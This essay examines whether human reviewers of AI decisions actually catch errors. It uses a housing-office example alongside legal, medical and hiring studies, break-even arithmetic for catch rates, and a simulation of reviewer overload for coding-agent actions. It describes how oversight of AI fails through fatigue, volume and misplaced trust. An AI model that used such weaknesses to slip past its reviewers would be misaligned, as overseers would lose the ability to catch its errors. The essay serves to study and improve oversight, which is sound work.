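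The defence is less successful against Green's claim about legitimacy, because it assumes that the office would use the system anyway. Suppose caseworkers without the software would make six mistakes in 500 decisions. The office adopts the system because a reviewer will check it, and ten wrong decisions now get past the reviewer each week. The reviewer has prevented 40 mistakes, but tenants are still worse off than before. If the caseworkers would have made 30 mistakes, the reviewed system would be a clear improvement. The defence therefore depends on how the reviewed system compares with caseworkers working without it. The office may never have made that comparison, and Green's first stage would be a good time to make it.

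Another reply is that a public body may owe people a human decision, however accurate its software is. Green cites Aziz Huq and Reuben Binns on this question. A tenant who could lose her rent money might reasonably want a person to consider her circumstances and answer for the result. The ICO's requirement that a human be involved in every case reflects a similar concern. On this view, showing that reviewers miss errors doesn't settle whether to keep the reviewers.

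But the tenant gets what she is owed only if somebody decides her case. A reviewer who approves the draft decision after glancing at the summary has given her only a signature, and she may be less likely to challenge the outcome if the letter says that a person made the decision. The reply is a better argument for giving some people a proper hearing, such as a call from a caseworker before any payment stops, than for having one reviewer sign 500 drafts a week.

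The best reply is that the leading sceptics do not want to remove people from the process. Green does not call for simply abolishing human oversight, but asks agencies to prove that it works and to stop treating it as a substitute for a sound system. Chiodo and colleagues want people more involved. Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of supports, including having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, limiting what an agent may do without approval, enforced breaks, and regular practice without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested in 1983 that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. In the housing office, the reviewer could decide a few files from scratch every week.

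Mitchell and colleagues also recommend what amounts to seeded cases, cases with a known error that an organisation places in the queue to test whether reviewers catch it. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A housing office that used seeded cases would probably need to tell its reviewer about them and keep them few. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may also dislike designs that make them rely on AI less.

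This reply removes much of the apparent conflict with people who regard a properly equipped reviewer as a real safeguard. Both sides would give the housing reviewer the payslip, more time and a working "reject" button. They differ over what to do when nobody knows whether the reviewer can do the job. Someone who trusts a well-equipped reviewer might launch the system and improve the review as problems appear. Green would not let the office use the system until it had evidence that the review works. To collect that evidence, the office must first decide which errors the reviewer is there to catch.

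## The view that each reviewer needs one defined job

The instruction "review the AI system's decisions" in a job description doesn't specify which errors the reviewer should catch, though the housing office might think it does. A careful reader might compare every figure with the payslip. A former caseworker might look for tenants who deserve an exception, and somebody who has dealt with evictions might worry most about payments that stop just before the rent is due. Each could work hard all week and let through mistakes that the others would have caught.

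Some writers think review often fails because the reviewer's job is poorly defined, before tiredness or misplaced trust in the system has had any effect. They believe an organisation should decide what a reviewer is for before choosing the person, the screen and the powers that go with the job.

### Saying what the person is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers rarely say what they want a person in the loop to do. The three American law professors disagree with each other about whether people or algorithms generally decide better, and they take no side on which decisions to automate. They object that lawmakers who want a person involved tend to add one carelessly.

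They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that algorithms handle unusual cases badly and people handle them well, so he or she adds a person, expecting to get the strengths of both. But someone who used to decide cases now has to watch for mistakes in a stream of mostly correct decisions, which takes a different skill. The person and the machine form a new system, which can fail in ways that neither would alone.

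One of their examples is the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain in 2017, in which ten sailors died. The ship's touchscreen navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. A notice on the screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither of two helmsmen noticed the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. The system wasn't AI, but the captain distrusted the machine and took over, as people hope a human in the loop will do.

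Crootof and colleagues therefore want any rule that requires a person to state that person's purpose. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the person has improved anything. They list nine purposes, which can overlap:

- corrective: improving decisions by catching factual errors, adjusting for someone's circumstances or countering bias;
- resilience: taking over, or stopping the system, when it breaks down;
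- justificatory: giving reasons that the people affected can accept or contest;
- dignitary: showing respect for the person whose case it is;
- accountability: being the one who answers for the decision;
- stand-in: showing that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it works;
- friction: slowing the system down;
- "warm body": keeping a human in a job; and
- interface: helping people use the system, as a clerk does by typing in a customer's details.

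These purposes call for different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A reviewer who explains decisions needs to understand how the system reached them but doesn't need the power to change them, and a reviewer who is there only to absorb the blame needs no power at all.

The corrective and dignitary purposes can easily conflict. In a working day of seven and a half hours, the housing reviewer has four and a half minutes for each of 100 drafts. Suppose the office also wants the reviewer to phone the ten tenants a day whose payments are about to stop. At 15 minutes each, the calls take two and a half hours and leave three minutes per draft. By calling, the reviewer treats those tenants with more respect and may learn facts that are in nobody's file, but has a third less time to find mistakes in the drafts. Crootof and colleagues accept that giving up some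 accuracy for dignity may be worthwhile. They suggest that a human judge might be worth having in criminal sentencing even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better. The housing office could make a similar choice, or hire a second person, but it is unlikely to notice that it has a choice if the job description says only "review".

The stated purpose of having a reviewer can also hide another. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals who want to protect their jobs often argue that they are needed to catch errors. They may well be right, but if the concern is errors, more accurate software might work better than another member of staff. An organisation that has confused the two purposes may never consider that option.

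Article 14 of the AI Act also mixes purposes. Crootof and colleagues, writing about the 2021 draft, read its goal of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as partly corrective and partly dignitary. They suggest that lawmakers who don't want to choose a purpose require whoever designs or uses the system to state the human reviewer's purpose. A well-defended answer could lead to lighter scrutiny, and a refusal to answer could lead to a fine.

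American railway regulation shows that such demands can be quite specific. Designers of automatic train-control systems must allow for the operator's imperfect memory and limited capacity to process information. Companies must also write down their assumptions about how people will perform, so that someone can check them later. The housing office, for example, might assume that the reviewer will notice back pay on a payslip. Crootof and colleagues point out that heavy regulation of this kind comes from industries where failures kill people, and that it may cost too much elsewhere. The housing office could still write down its assumption at almost no cost.

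### Dividing oversight between levels

A reviewer who reads one file at a time will miss faults that show up only across many files, even if the office has defined the reviewer's purpose well. Gaube and colleagues address this with a framework that divides oversight into at least three layers. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany.

People in the real-time layer watch individual outputs and correct them before they do harm. People in the systemic layer watch how the system behaves over days or weeks, and can retrain it, redesign it or change the workflow around it. People in the compliance layer enforce the law and the organisation's contracts. In the framework's hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI system's report on one patient's scan, while a clinical safety officer looks at patterns of false alarms and missed findings.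 A governance committee can then limit the system to certain groups of patients.

Each layer is a set of roles, and one person may hold several. The radiologist who overrides a wrong finding also contributes to systemic oversight by reporting several similar errors. People can also pass problems between layers, so a reviewer who can't fix a fault can send it to another layer. In the housing office, the reviewer would work in the real-time layer and an analyst in the systemic one, and a compliance officer might check that the letters tell tenants how to appeal.

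Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that this clarified who was responsible for what. Because they did this on paper, the exercise shows that the template helps people plan oversight, but it does not show whether staff who follow the plan catch more errors.

### One person in the loop and on the loop

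Organisations often give one person two of these roles. Baum and Laux examine what happens when the same person is both in the loop and on the loop, using the example of a driver in a largely autonomous car. The driver is in the loop for choosing the destination, because the car can't set one without them. They are also on the loop for the driving itself, watching the car and ready to take over.

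Baum and Laux see no logical problem with this but think it creates tensions. Someone whose action keeps a process going knows it well, but may lose the critical distance needed to judge it and may have a conflict of interest.

Both problems would arise if the housing office asked its reviewer, who signs every draft, to report each month on whether the system was safe to keep using. If the reviewer rejects 40 drafts a week, all of them correctly, the reviewer's records show an error rate of 8%, but the true rate is 10% because the reviewer approved the other drafts with errors. If a colleague later found those errors, the reviewer would have to report both that the system made more errors than the records showed and that the reviewer had approved them.

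A reviewer can also lose independence gradually. Baum and Laux ask whether a person could in principle have reached the same judgement without the system. They describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the system's predictions. The clinician can still override an alert, but does so using ideas about risk learned from the system. This is an illustration, not a finding, but something similar could happen in the housing office. After a year of reviewing drafts, a reviewer might start to think of a tenant's income as the total on the latest payslip.

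For cases where the person in the loop is the only plausible overseer, Baum and Laux propose two remedies. One is to add someone independent at the systemic or compliance level, who can supply the distance that the front-line person lacks. The other is to design the system to show where the reviewer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. In the housing office, a caseworker could decide 20 files a month without seeing the drafts, and the reviewer could then look at the cases where they disagreed. Baum and Laux say neither remedy removes the tension.

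### Three jobs in one review

Even after the office separates levels and positions, the housing reviewer still has a single draft that could be wrong in several ways. The office can divide this work by the question the reviewer must answer. Checking factual support means asking whether each claim's source supports it. Applying policy means asking whether the system used the right rule and whether an exception is due. Approving a consequential action means asking whether it should happen now, given how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

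Checking factual support is what Crootof and colleagues call error correction. Applying policy is largely what they call situational correction, which means adjusting a general recommendation to someone's circumstances. Approving an action combines two other roles they describe, friction and resilience.

| | Checking factual support | Applying policy | Approving a consequential action |
|---|---|---|---|
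| Question | Does the cited source back each claim? | Is this the right rule, and is an exception due? | Should this happen now, given its scale and reversibility? |
| Material the reviewer must see | The draft and the complete original documents | The checked facts, the documents behind them, the current rules and the guidance on exceptions | The exact action, its timing, the number of people affected and the way to reverse it |
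| Expertise | Reading this type of document accurately | Knowing the rules and their purpose, preferably from casework | Knowing what the action does to people once it leaves the office |
| Permitted responses | Accept; correct a claim to match its source; reject it as unsupported; escalate if a document is missing | Accept; change the outcome; reject; escalate if the rule is unclear | Accept; delay the action or reduce its scale; reject; escalate if it is very large or irreversible |
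| Typical failure | The source looks plausible and nobody opens it | The facts are right but the rule is wrong or out of date, or an exception was due | The decision is correct, so nobody considers its timing or scale |
| Measure of success | Catch rate on seeded cases with unsupported claims, and the share of sound claims wrongly rejected | Agreement with experienced caseworkers who decide the same files independently | Harm from actions the office later reversed, weighed against harm from needless delays |

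### Checking factual support

Court filings are an unusually public record of people failing at this job. A lawyer has an AI tool draft a filing, the draft cites cases that don't exist, and the lawyer, who is the human reviewer, signs and submits it.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a database of court decisions about invented citations and other false material from generative AI. *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which the software vendor Vaquill compiled from his data, counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

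These figures show how often courts dealt with the problem, not how often lawyers fail to check. Charlotin points out that the database doesn't cover all fake citations. The increase could come from more lawyers using AI, or from more judges and opponents looking for invented cases. Nobody can work out a catch rate from the data either, because nobody knows how many false citations lawyers found and removed before filing.

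The penalties vary widely. In *Gregoire v. Board of Trustees of SF BART*, which Charlotin lists under 6 May 2026, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 over one invented case. It also required the lawyer to take further training and send the order to the client and the bar. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a much harsher order in Alabama, where the court made a lawyer pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

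These cases suggest that reviewers can miss errors even when they are well equipped to catch them. A lawyer normally has the expertise to read a case, the authority to delete a citation and a strong personal reason to get it right. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the problem has persisted despite standing orders from courts, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Some of these lawyers may have read the draft to see whether the argument was persuasive without ever opening the cases it cited.

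A narrower instruction might help. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new court rule under which filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". It is much easier to tell whether a lawyer has done that than whether the lawyer has "reviewed" a filing. Lawyers still need to make this check when they use specialist software. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

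The errors in Charlotin's database, as Pfefferkorn lists them, show why it matters how thoroughly a reviewer checks. A lawyer can expose an invented case by looking it up. The lawyer has to open the case and search for the words to find a false quotation, and has to read the case to find that a filing misrepresents it. A housing reviewer who confirms that a payslip is in the file has done only the equivalent of looking up the case.

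### Applying policy

The database also includes filings that rely on cases a later court has overturned. A filing may quote such a case accurately and describe it fairly, so a lawyer who checked only factual support would let it through. The mistake is in the choice of rule, and to find it the lawyer needs to know what other courts have decided since.

Choosing the right rule is only part of this job, because a rule can be correct in general and wrong for a particular person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment and assumes that blood transfusions will be available. The assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, or in a clinic that has no blood. A doctor who knows the patient should notice this and adjust the estimate.

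Gaube and colleagues work through a more detailed example in their 2026 framework. An AI system transcribes applicants' recorded interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 based on the transcript. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager has to decide for each applicant whether the score is fit to use. If it isn't, the manager ignores it and assesses the applicant independently.

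In this example, the manager normally uses the score but makes an exception when the transcript is unreliable. A manager who saw only a score of 42 couldn't tell that the transcript was unreliable, so the framework adds a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors. The manager also has to fill the post quickly, which is a reason not to look too hard for exceptions. Gaube and colleagues invented the case to show how an organisation could specify the job, so it isn't evidence of how well real managers would do it. The evidence for this job is much more limited than the court record on invented citations.

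A policy reviewer can make too many exceptions as well as too few. Crootof and colleagues warn that if people adjust every recommendation, an organisation loses the fairness of treating similar cases alike. If one housing reviewer always excludes overdue overtime and another always counts it, two tenants with identical payslips will get different outcomes. The office needs written guidance on common exceptions, and reviewers need to escalate uncommon ones.

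This also makes success harder to measure, because policy questions don't always have an agreed answer. The office could ask two experienced caseworkers to decide the same 100 files separately. If they agreed on only 85, the office couldn't reasonably expect the reviewer to agree with either of them on 95. The 15 files they disagreed on would show the office where its rules are unclear.

### Approving a consequential action

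Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a system called MIDAS that flagged claimants for fraud and sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody was checking. If they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without anyone's approval. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93%. When a human reviewer was involved, 44% of the fraud findings were still wrong. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

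The reviewers may not account for the whole gap between 93% and 44%, since the cases that reached them may have been different from the start. But much of the harm came from the timing. A reviewer whose only job was to decide whether to take a person's wages now could have asked whether that person had ever seen the questionnaire, and could have paused the action without knowing anything about the evidence of fraud.

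Developers have begun to build this kind of approval into AI agents. OpenAI designed its browsing agent Operator, released in 2025, to wait for the user's confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences. The user had to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and it declined some high-risk tasks. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by an agent, and cases where users have set their own limits. These measures show where developers and regulators want a person to decide, but not how well people make those decisions. A "Proceed?" box lets the user stop an action but doesn't tell them how many people it will affect or how to undo it. Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue.

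A group of decisions can be too risky to release together even if each looks sound. Suppose the housing office updates its records and the system drafts 200 decisions to stop payments on the same Friday. If one in ten is wrong, releasing them all would wrongly cut off about 20 tenants. The person approving the action could instead release 20 first, putting about two tenants at risk, and wait a week for complaints before releasing the rest.

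Delay also causes harm, and how much depends on the action. The office can try to recover money it paid by mistake, but restarting a payment it wrongly stopped won't remove a late fee or withdraw an eviction notice. So the office could reasonably approve new payments quickly and hold decisions to stop payments for longer. Holding every decision for a week would avoid some harm but leave new claimants without help.

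### One draft, three answers

A reviewer could reach different conclusions about the tenant's draft depending on which job they were given. Suppose the office's rules count regular monthly earnings and exclude one-off back pay. According to the draft, her March payslip shows £2,100, the limit is £1,900 and her payment should therefore stop. Her next payment is due on Friday and her rent on Monday.

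The person checking factual support finds £2,100 on the payslip and £1,900 in the rules. Both claims in the draft match their sources, so it passes. If the draft had said that she "now earns £2,100 a month", the reviewer should have rejected it, because a single payslip that includes £500 of overdue overtime doesn't show that.

The person applying policy subtracts the £500 and gets £1,600, which is below the limit. The draft fails, and the reviewer overrides it so that the payment continues.

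If the policy reviewer misses the overtime, the person approving the action can still prevent the harm. They see that a payment is about to stop three days before the rent is due and that there is no record of anyone speaking to the tenant. They delay the stop and ask a caseworker to phone the tenant, who explains the overtime. The approver has protected her without noticing that the system applied the rule wrongly.

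Other drafts would have different problems. If her neighbour has had a permanent pay rise to £2,100, the facts and the rule both support stopping his payment. But if the letter to him would arrive after the missed payment, the person approving the action might delay the stop by a month to give him time to plan. In a third case, the system might attach a payslip from another tenant with the same surname. A policy reviewer who received only the figures would find the rule correctly applied, and only someone who checked the name on the payslip would catch the mistake.

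### When to separate the jobs

This doesn't mean the housing office needs three people for every draft. Many reviewers could do two or three of these jobs competently. An experienced caseworker, for example, can both read a payslip and apply the income rule. If a draft only continues a payment at the same rate, the reviewer has little of consequence to approve.

The office could still separate the questions on the screen. The reviewer would first confirm the facts against the documents, then choose the rule, and then decide when the outcome should take effect, recording each answer separately. This would be cheaper than hiring more reviewers and would make it harder for a reviewer to answer all three questions after one glance. It would also show which question a rejected draft had failed, making a reason code more informative.

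Assigning the jobs to different people is more useful when the jobs need different expertise. A hospital employee might be excellent at checking quotations from medical records but shouldn't decide whether a patient is an exception to a treatment guideline. Incentives are another reason to separate the jobs. If a manager judges the housing reviewer by how quickly the queue clears, that reviewer is a poor choice to decide which payments should wait.

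The case for separation is strongest when an action is hard to reverse or affects many people at once. A reviewer who has checked the documents and chosen the rule has in effect decided that the payment should stop, and may find it hard to argue for waiting. A second person can review the action without having to defend the earlier work. The office could use a second reviewer only for stopped payments and large reductions, and let one reviewer handle everything else.

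Small organisations may have nobody to spare for the independent check that Baum and Laux recommend. A housing charity with one reviewer could ask someone from another charity to look at a sample of its decisions every month. The check would come too late to help the tenants in the sample, but it could reveal errors that the reviewer kept making.

### When each reviewer assumes another has checked

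Splitting the work can also weaken it, because people tend to do less when others share a duty. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles and decision thresholds in their hiring example, they found that two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They concluded that the example needed clearer roles and accountability. In their air traffic control example, they similarly warn about unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors.

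The effect could be large enough to make two reviewers worse than one. Suppose two housing reviewers perform the same check on every draft. If each independently caught 80% of the wrong drafts they saw, only two of the week's 50 wrong drafts would get past both. But if the first relaxed and caught only 60% because a colleague would look later, and the second caught only 20% of the remainder because they assumed the first had been careful, 16 would get through. A single reviewer who caught 80% would miss ten.

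Defined jobs partly answer this objection. A reviewer who has to confirm figures against payslips can't easily assume that a colleague deciding when to stop a payment has already done it. The office can strengthen this division by naming one person for each question and holding the draft until all of them have answered. It can also measure each job separately, so that a reviewer's failures aren't hidden by a colleague's good results.

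But information can still get lost between the jobs. The person checking the tenant's payslip may see the overtime line and think, correctly, that exceptions are somebody else's job. If they pass on only "income verified: £2,100", the policy reviewer has no reason to suspect that an exception is due, and the tenant loses her payment even though both people did what the office asked. So the policy reviewer needs the original payslip as well as the verified figure, and anyone who notices something odd needs a place to record it, even if it falls outside their job.

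Dividing the work also removes useful overlap, because each type of error may have only one person looking for it. Suppose that of the 50 wrong drafts, 15 contain unsupported facts, 30 apply the wrong rule and five are badly timed. If each specialist catches 80% of the errors in their own job, ten wrong drafts still get through, the same as with one general reviewer. Splitting the work helps only if concentrating on one question makes people better at answering it. If this focus raised each catch rate to 90%, five would get through.

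That improvement is plausible, but Crootof and colleagues argue for it from law and engineering, and don't compare organisations that divide review with those that don't. The housing office could run a small comparison itself. A single reviewer would handle whole drafts for one month, and specialists would split the jobs the next month, with the same mix of seeded errors in both. To make the comparison fair, the office would also need to count staff hours and give the single reviewer as much time per draft as the specialists had between them.

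## Whether reviewers catch errors, and how volume changes the answer

A housing reviewer who catches 60% of errors stops 30 of the 50 wrong drafts each week and lets 20 through. The reviewer will also override some correct drafts. If they override 2% of the 450 correct drafts, they add nine errors, and the office makes 29 wrong decisions a week instead of the 50 the system would have made alone.

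In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites research in which overseers introduced errors into outputs that had been accurate or fair, and it reports that people and AI systems together rarely do better than the system alone. A reviewer who caught few wrong drafts and overturned many correct ones could leave tenants worse off than no reviewer at all.

### The catch rate at which review breaks even

Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate, and f the share of right drafts that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the share of decisions that are wrong is:

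p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Without review the share is simply p. Review therefore helps only if the errors it removes, pc, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − p)f, which means that:

c > f(1 − p)/p

For the housing office, this gives 0.02 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 18%. A reviewer who catches 18% of the wrong drafts stops nine errors and adds nine. If the reviewer catches a smaller share, the office would make fewer mistakes without the review.

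The break-even point rises steeply as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right drafts to spoil.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Break-even catch rate if the reviewer overturns 2% of right drafts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | None, since even a perfect catch rate would not make up for the added errors |

A reviewer would probably overturn fewer drafts as the system got better, but might also catch a smaller share of the errors.

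The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, although a wrongly stopped payment usually does more damage than a wrongly continued one. If the average missed error did three times as much harm as the average wrong override, the break-even catch rate would fall from 18% to 6%. The formula also assumes that the reviewer replaces each wrong draft with the right decision. If the reviewer rejects a correct draft without overriding it, a caseworker may still reach the right answer, but later.

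### Heart sounds and a failing AI system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested how people respond when a good AI system starts to fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, 13 November 2026). They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system, and told them it had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and 0% in the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

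Half the participants saw the AI system's answer before giving their own. The other half had to classify the sound first and could revise their answer after seeing the system's. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make people think about a case before they see the machine's recommendation.

In the first block, the AI system was wrong in one case in ten, like the housing system. Participants were right 81% of the time, so they made nearly twice as many errors as they would have by accepting every recommendation. As the system got worse, they were more accurate than it was but less accurate than people working unaided. There were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they rejected a wrong recommendation. In the last block they did so 58% of the time, a much better catch rate than 18%, but by then every recommendation was wrong.

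Judging first did not help overall. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The unaided answers of those who judged first stayed about as accurate, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing that the system had become less reliable, though 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

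The experiment has limits. Eighteen of the participants were students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants couldn't examine the patient or look up other clinical information, and a real system would seldom collapse within 40 cases. The experiment also took place in a quiet room with no queue of patients, which probably made the job easier than it would be in a clinic.

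### Advice from a biased system

Unlike an abnormal heart sound, discrimination usually shows up only across many decisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on whether human oversight prevents it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and played a game about repaying a loan. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

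About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw advice from a "fair" AI model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, they followed the generic model as readily as the others followed the fair one. Professionals deciding alone had tended to favour women. With the generic model, they favoured men instead and also discriminated against Italians. The fair model removed the bias against men but not the bias over nationality.

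The professionals also often went against the model. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following either model completely. People can evidently distrust a system enough to ignore good advice from it and still be influenced by its bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. However, the professionals had only a short profile of each applicant, so the result applies more to quick reviews of limited information than to a recruiter who has met the candidates.

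### Errors in fluent text

A study of doctors comes closer to the housing system, because it also involved written drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the replies (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*).

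Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to the medical reference service epocrates, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, so in other cases they edited a draft but left the mistake in. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

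With a catch rate of 30%, the housing reviewer would stop 15 wrong drafts but add nine errors, leaving 44 a week, six fewer than without review. The trustees probably expect a larger improvement from having a person check every draft. The study was small and used fictitious patients. A doctor who knew the patient might have noticed more.

People also miss errors when no AI advice is misleading them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. Peer reviewers also have to judge whether a paper is new and important, so the result may be due to a loosely defined job as much as to poor attention.

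### What the better reviewers had

Some reviewers do far better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician checking such a note will often remember what was said and can compare the note with that memory. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

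The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers is the Allegheny County finding that Green cites. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that child-welfare call screeners there often resisted erroneous risk scores. Screeners have the call itself to go on as well as the score. Later results have been less encouraging. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers who accept that child-welfare experts have corrected bad advice report that people in their own experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

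Independent information may explain much of the difference. The people classifying heart sounds had little beyond the recording that the AI system had already classified, so when they disagreed with it, they had no way to tell who was wrong. A housing reviewer who can see the payslip can tell by checking the overtime line.

Expertise also helps reviewers catch errors, but even experts miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, each group of radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and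 very experienced ones 46%. In the housing office, a reviewer with the inexperienced group's 20% would barely break even.

Experience can also make people slow to accept good advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI system that correctly identified every confirmed case of a severely narrowed heart valve. Cardiologists had misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases before seeing its advice, and their reports changed little afterwards, especially those of the most experienced. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 people in which radiologists showed a similar tendency. The AI model outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but its advice didn't improve their performance on average because they gave it too little weight. An experienced reviewer may therefore catch more errors but also overturn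 more correct outputs, and an office that measured only the catch rate would miss the second effect.

How easily the reviewer can check also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. It adds that explanations don't consistently help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. The housing reviewer can check the overtime in seconds if the payslip opens beside the draft, but if it is in a separate archive that takes three minutes to search, the search uses most of the time available for that draft.

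Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they got too little feedback to judge their own decisions or the AI system's performance, and they wanted more guidance on when to override it. The little feedback a housing reviewer gets is also lopsided, because tenants may appeal when their payments are wrongly stopped but have no reason to complain when payments wrongly continue. A reviewer could therefore spend years overturning drafts that correctly stopped payments without finding out.

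### Four and a half minutes a draft

The housing reviewer has 4.5 minutes per draft only by spending all 37.5 hours of the week on reviews, with no time for breaks, meetings or questions from colleagues. Clinicians in the simulations covered by *For the record* also took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, so the time is not absurd for one file, though it is less convincing for the hundredth file of the day.

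Writing up rejections also leaves reviewers less time to read drafts. The reviewer in the opening example rejects 39 drafts a week, 30 of them correctly. If each rejection takes ten minutes to write up, the write-ups take six and a half hours a week, and the time left for reading falls to about 3.7 minutes a draft. If checking a file properly takes ten minutes, the office needs more than 83 hours of reviewing a week, or over two full-time reviewers.

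*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which small groups with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI model's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer the model was likely to mark wrongly, or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops recorded participants' experiences rather than how many errors they caught, so they don't show which approach finds more errors.

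Health insurers work on a much larger scale. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes systems that may produce thousands of recommendations a day at a large American insurer. Reviewers study the most complex cases, check the others for irregularities and approve the batch. A reviewer who handled 1,000 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day would have 27 seconds for each. The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a vendor promoting a different approach. Arizona now requires a medical director to review certain denials individually, but insurers still have to pay for the time this takes.

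### When more review lets more errors through

Organisations worried about a risky system often send more of its outputs to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that beyond a certain point this makes the system less safe. Each routine case uses up some of the attention a dangerous case will need, so a reviewer who has just approved 300 harmless requests is likely to approve the harmful one that follows.

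Turan tested the idea with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or releasing software. An automated guard gave each action a risk score and sent those above a chosen threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set capacity. Each case beyond that lowered the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 cases, the safest threshold sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones still got through. When the guard sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

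These figures come from a simulation, not from human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. The curve overstates how well fresh reviewers catch errors, and it doesn't allow for reviewers recovering after a break.

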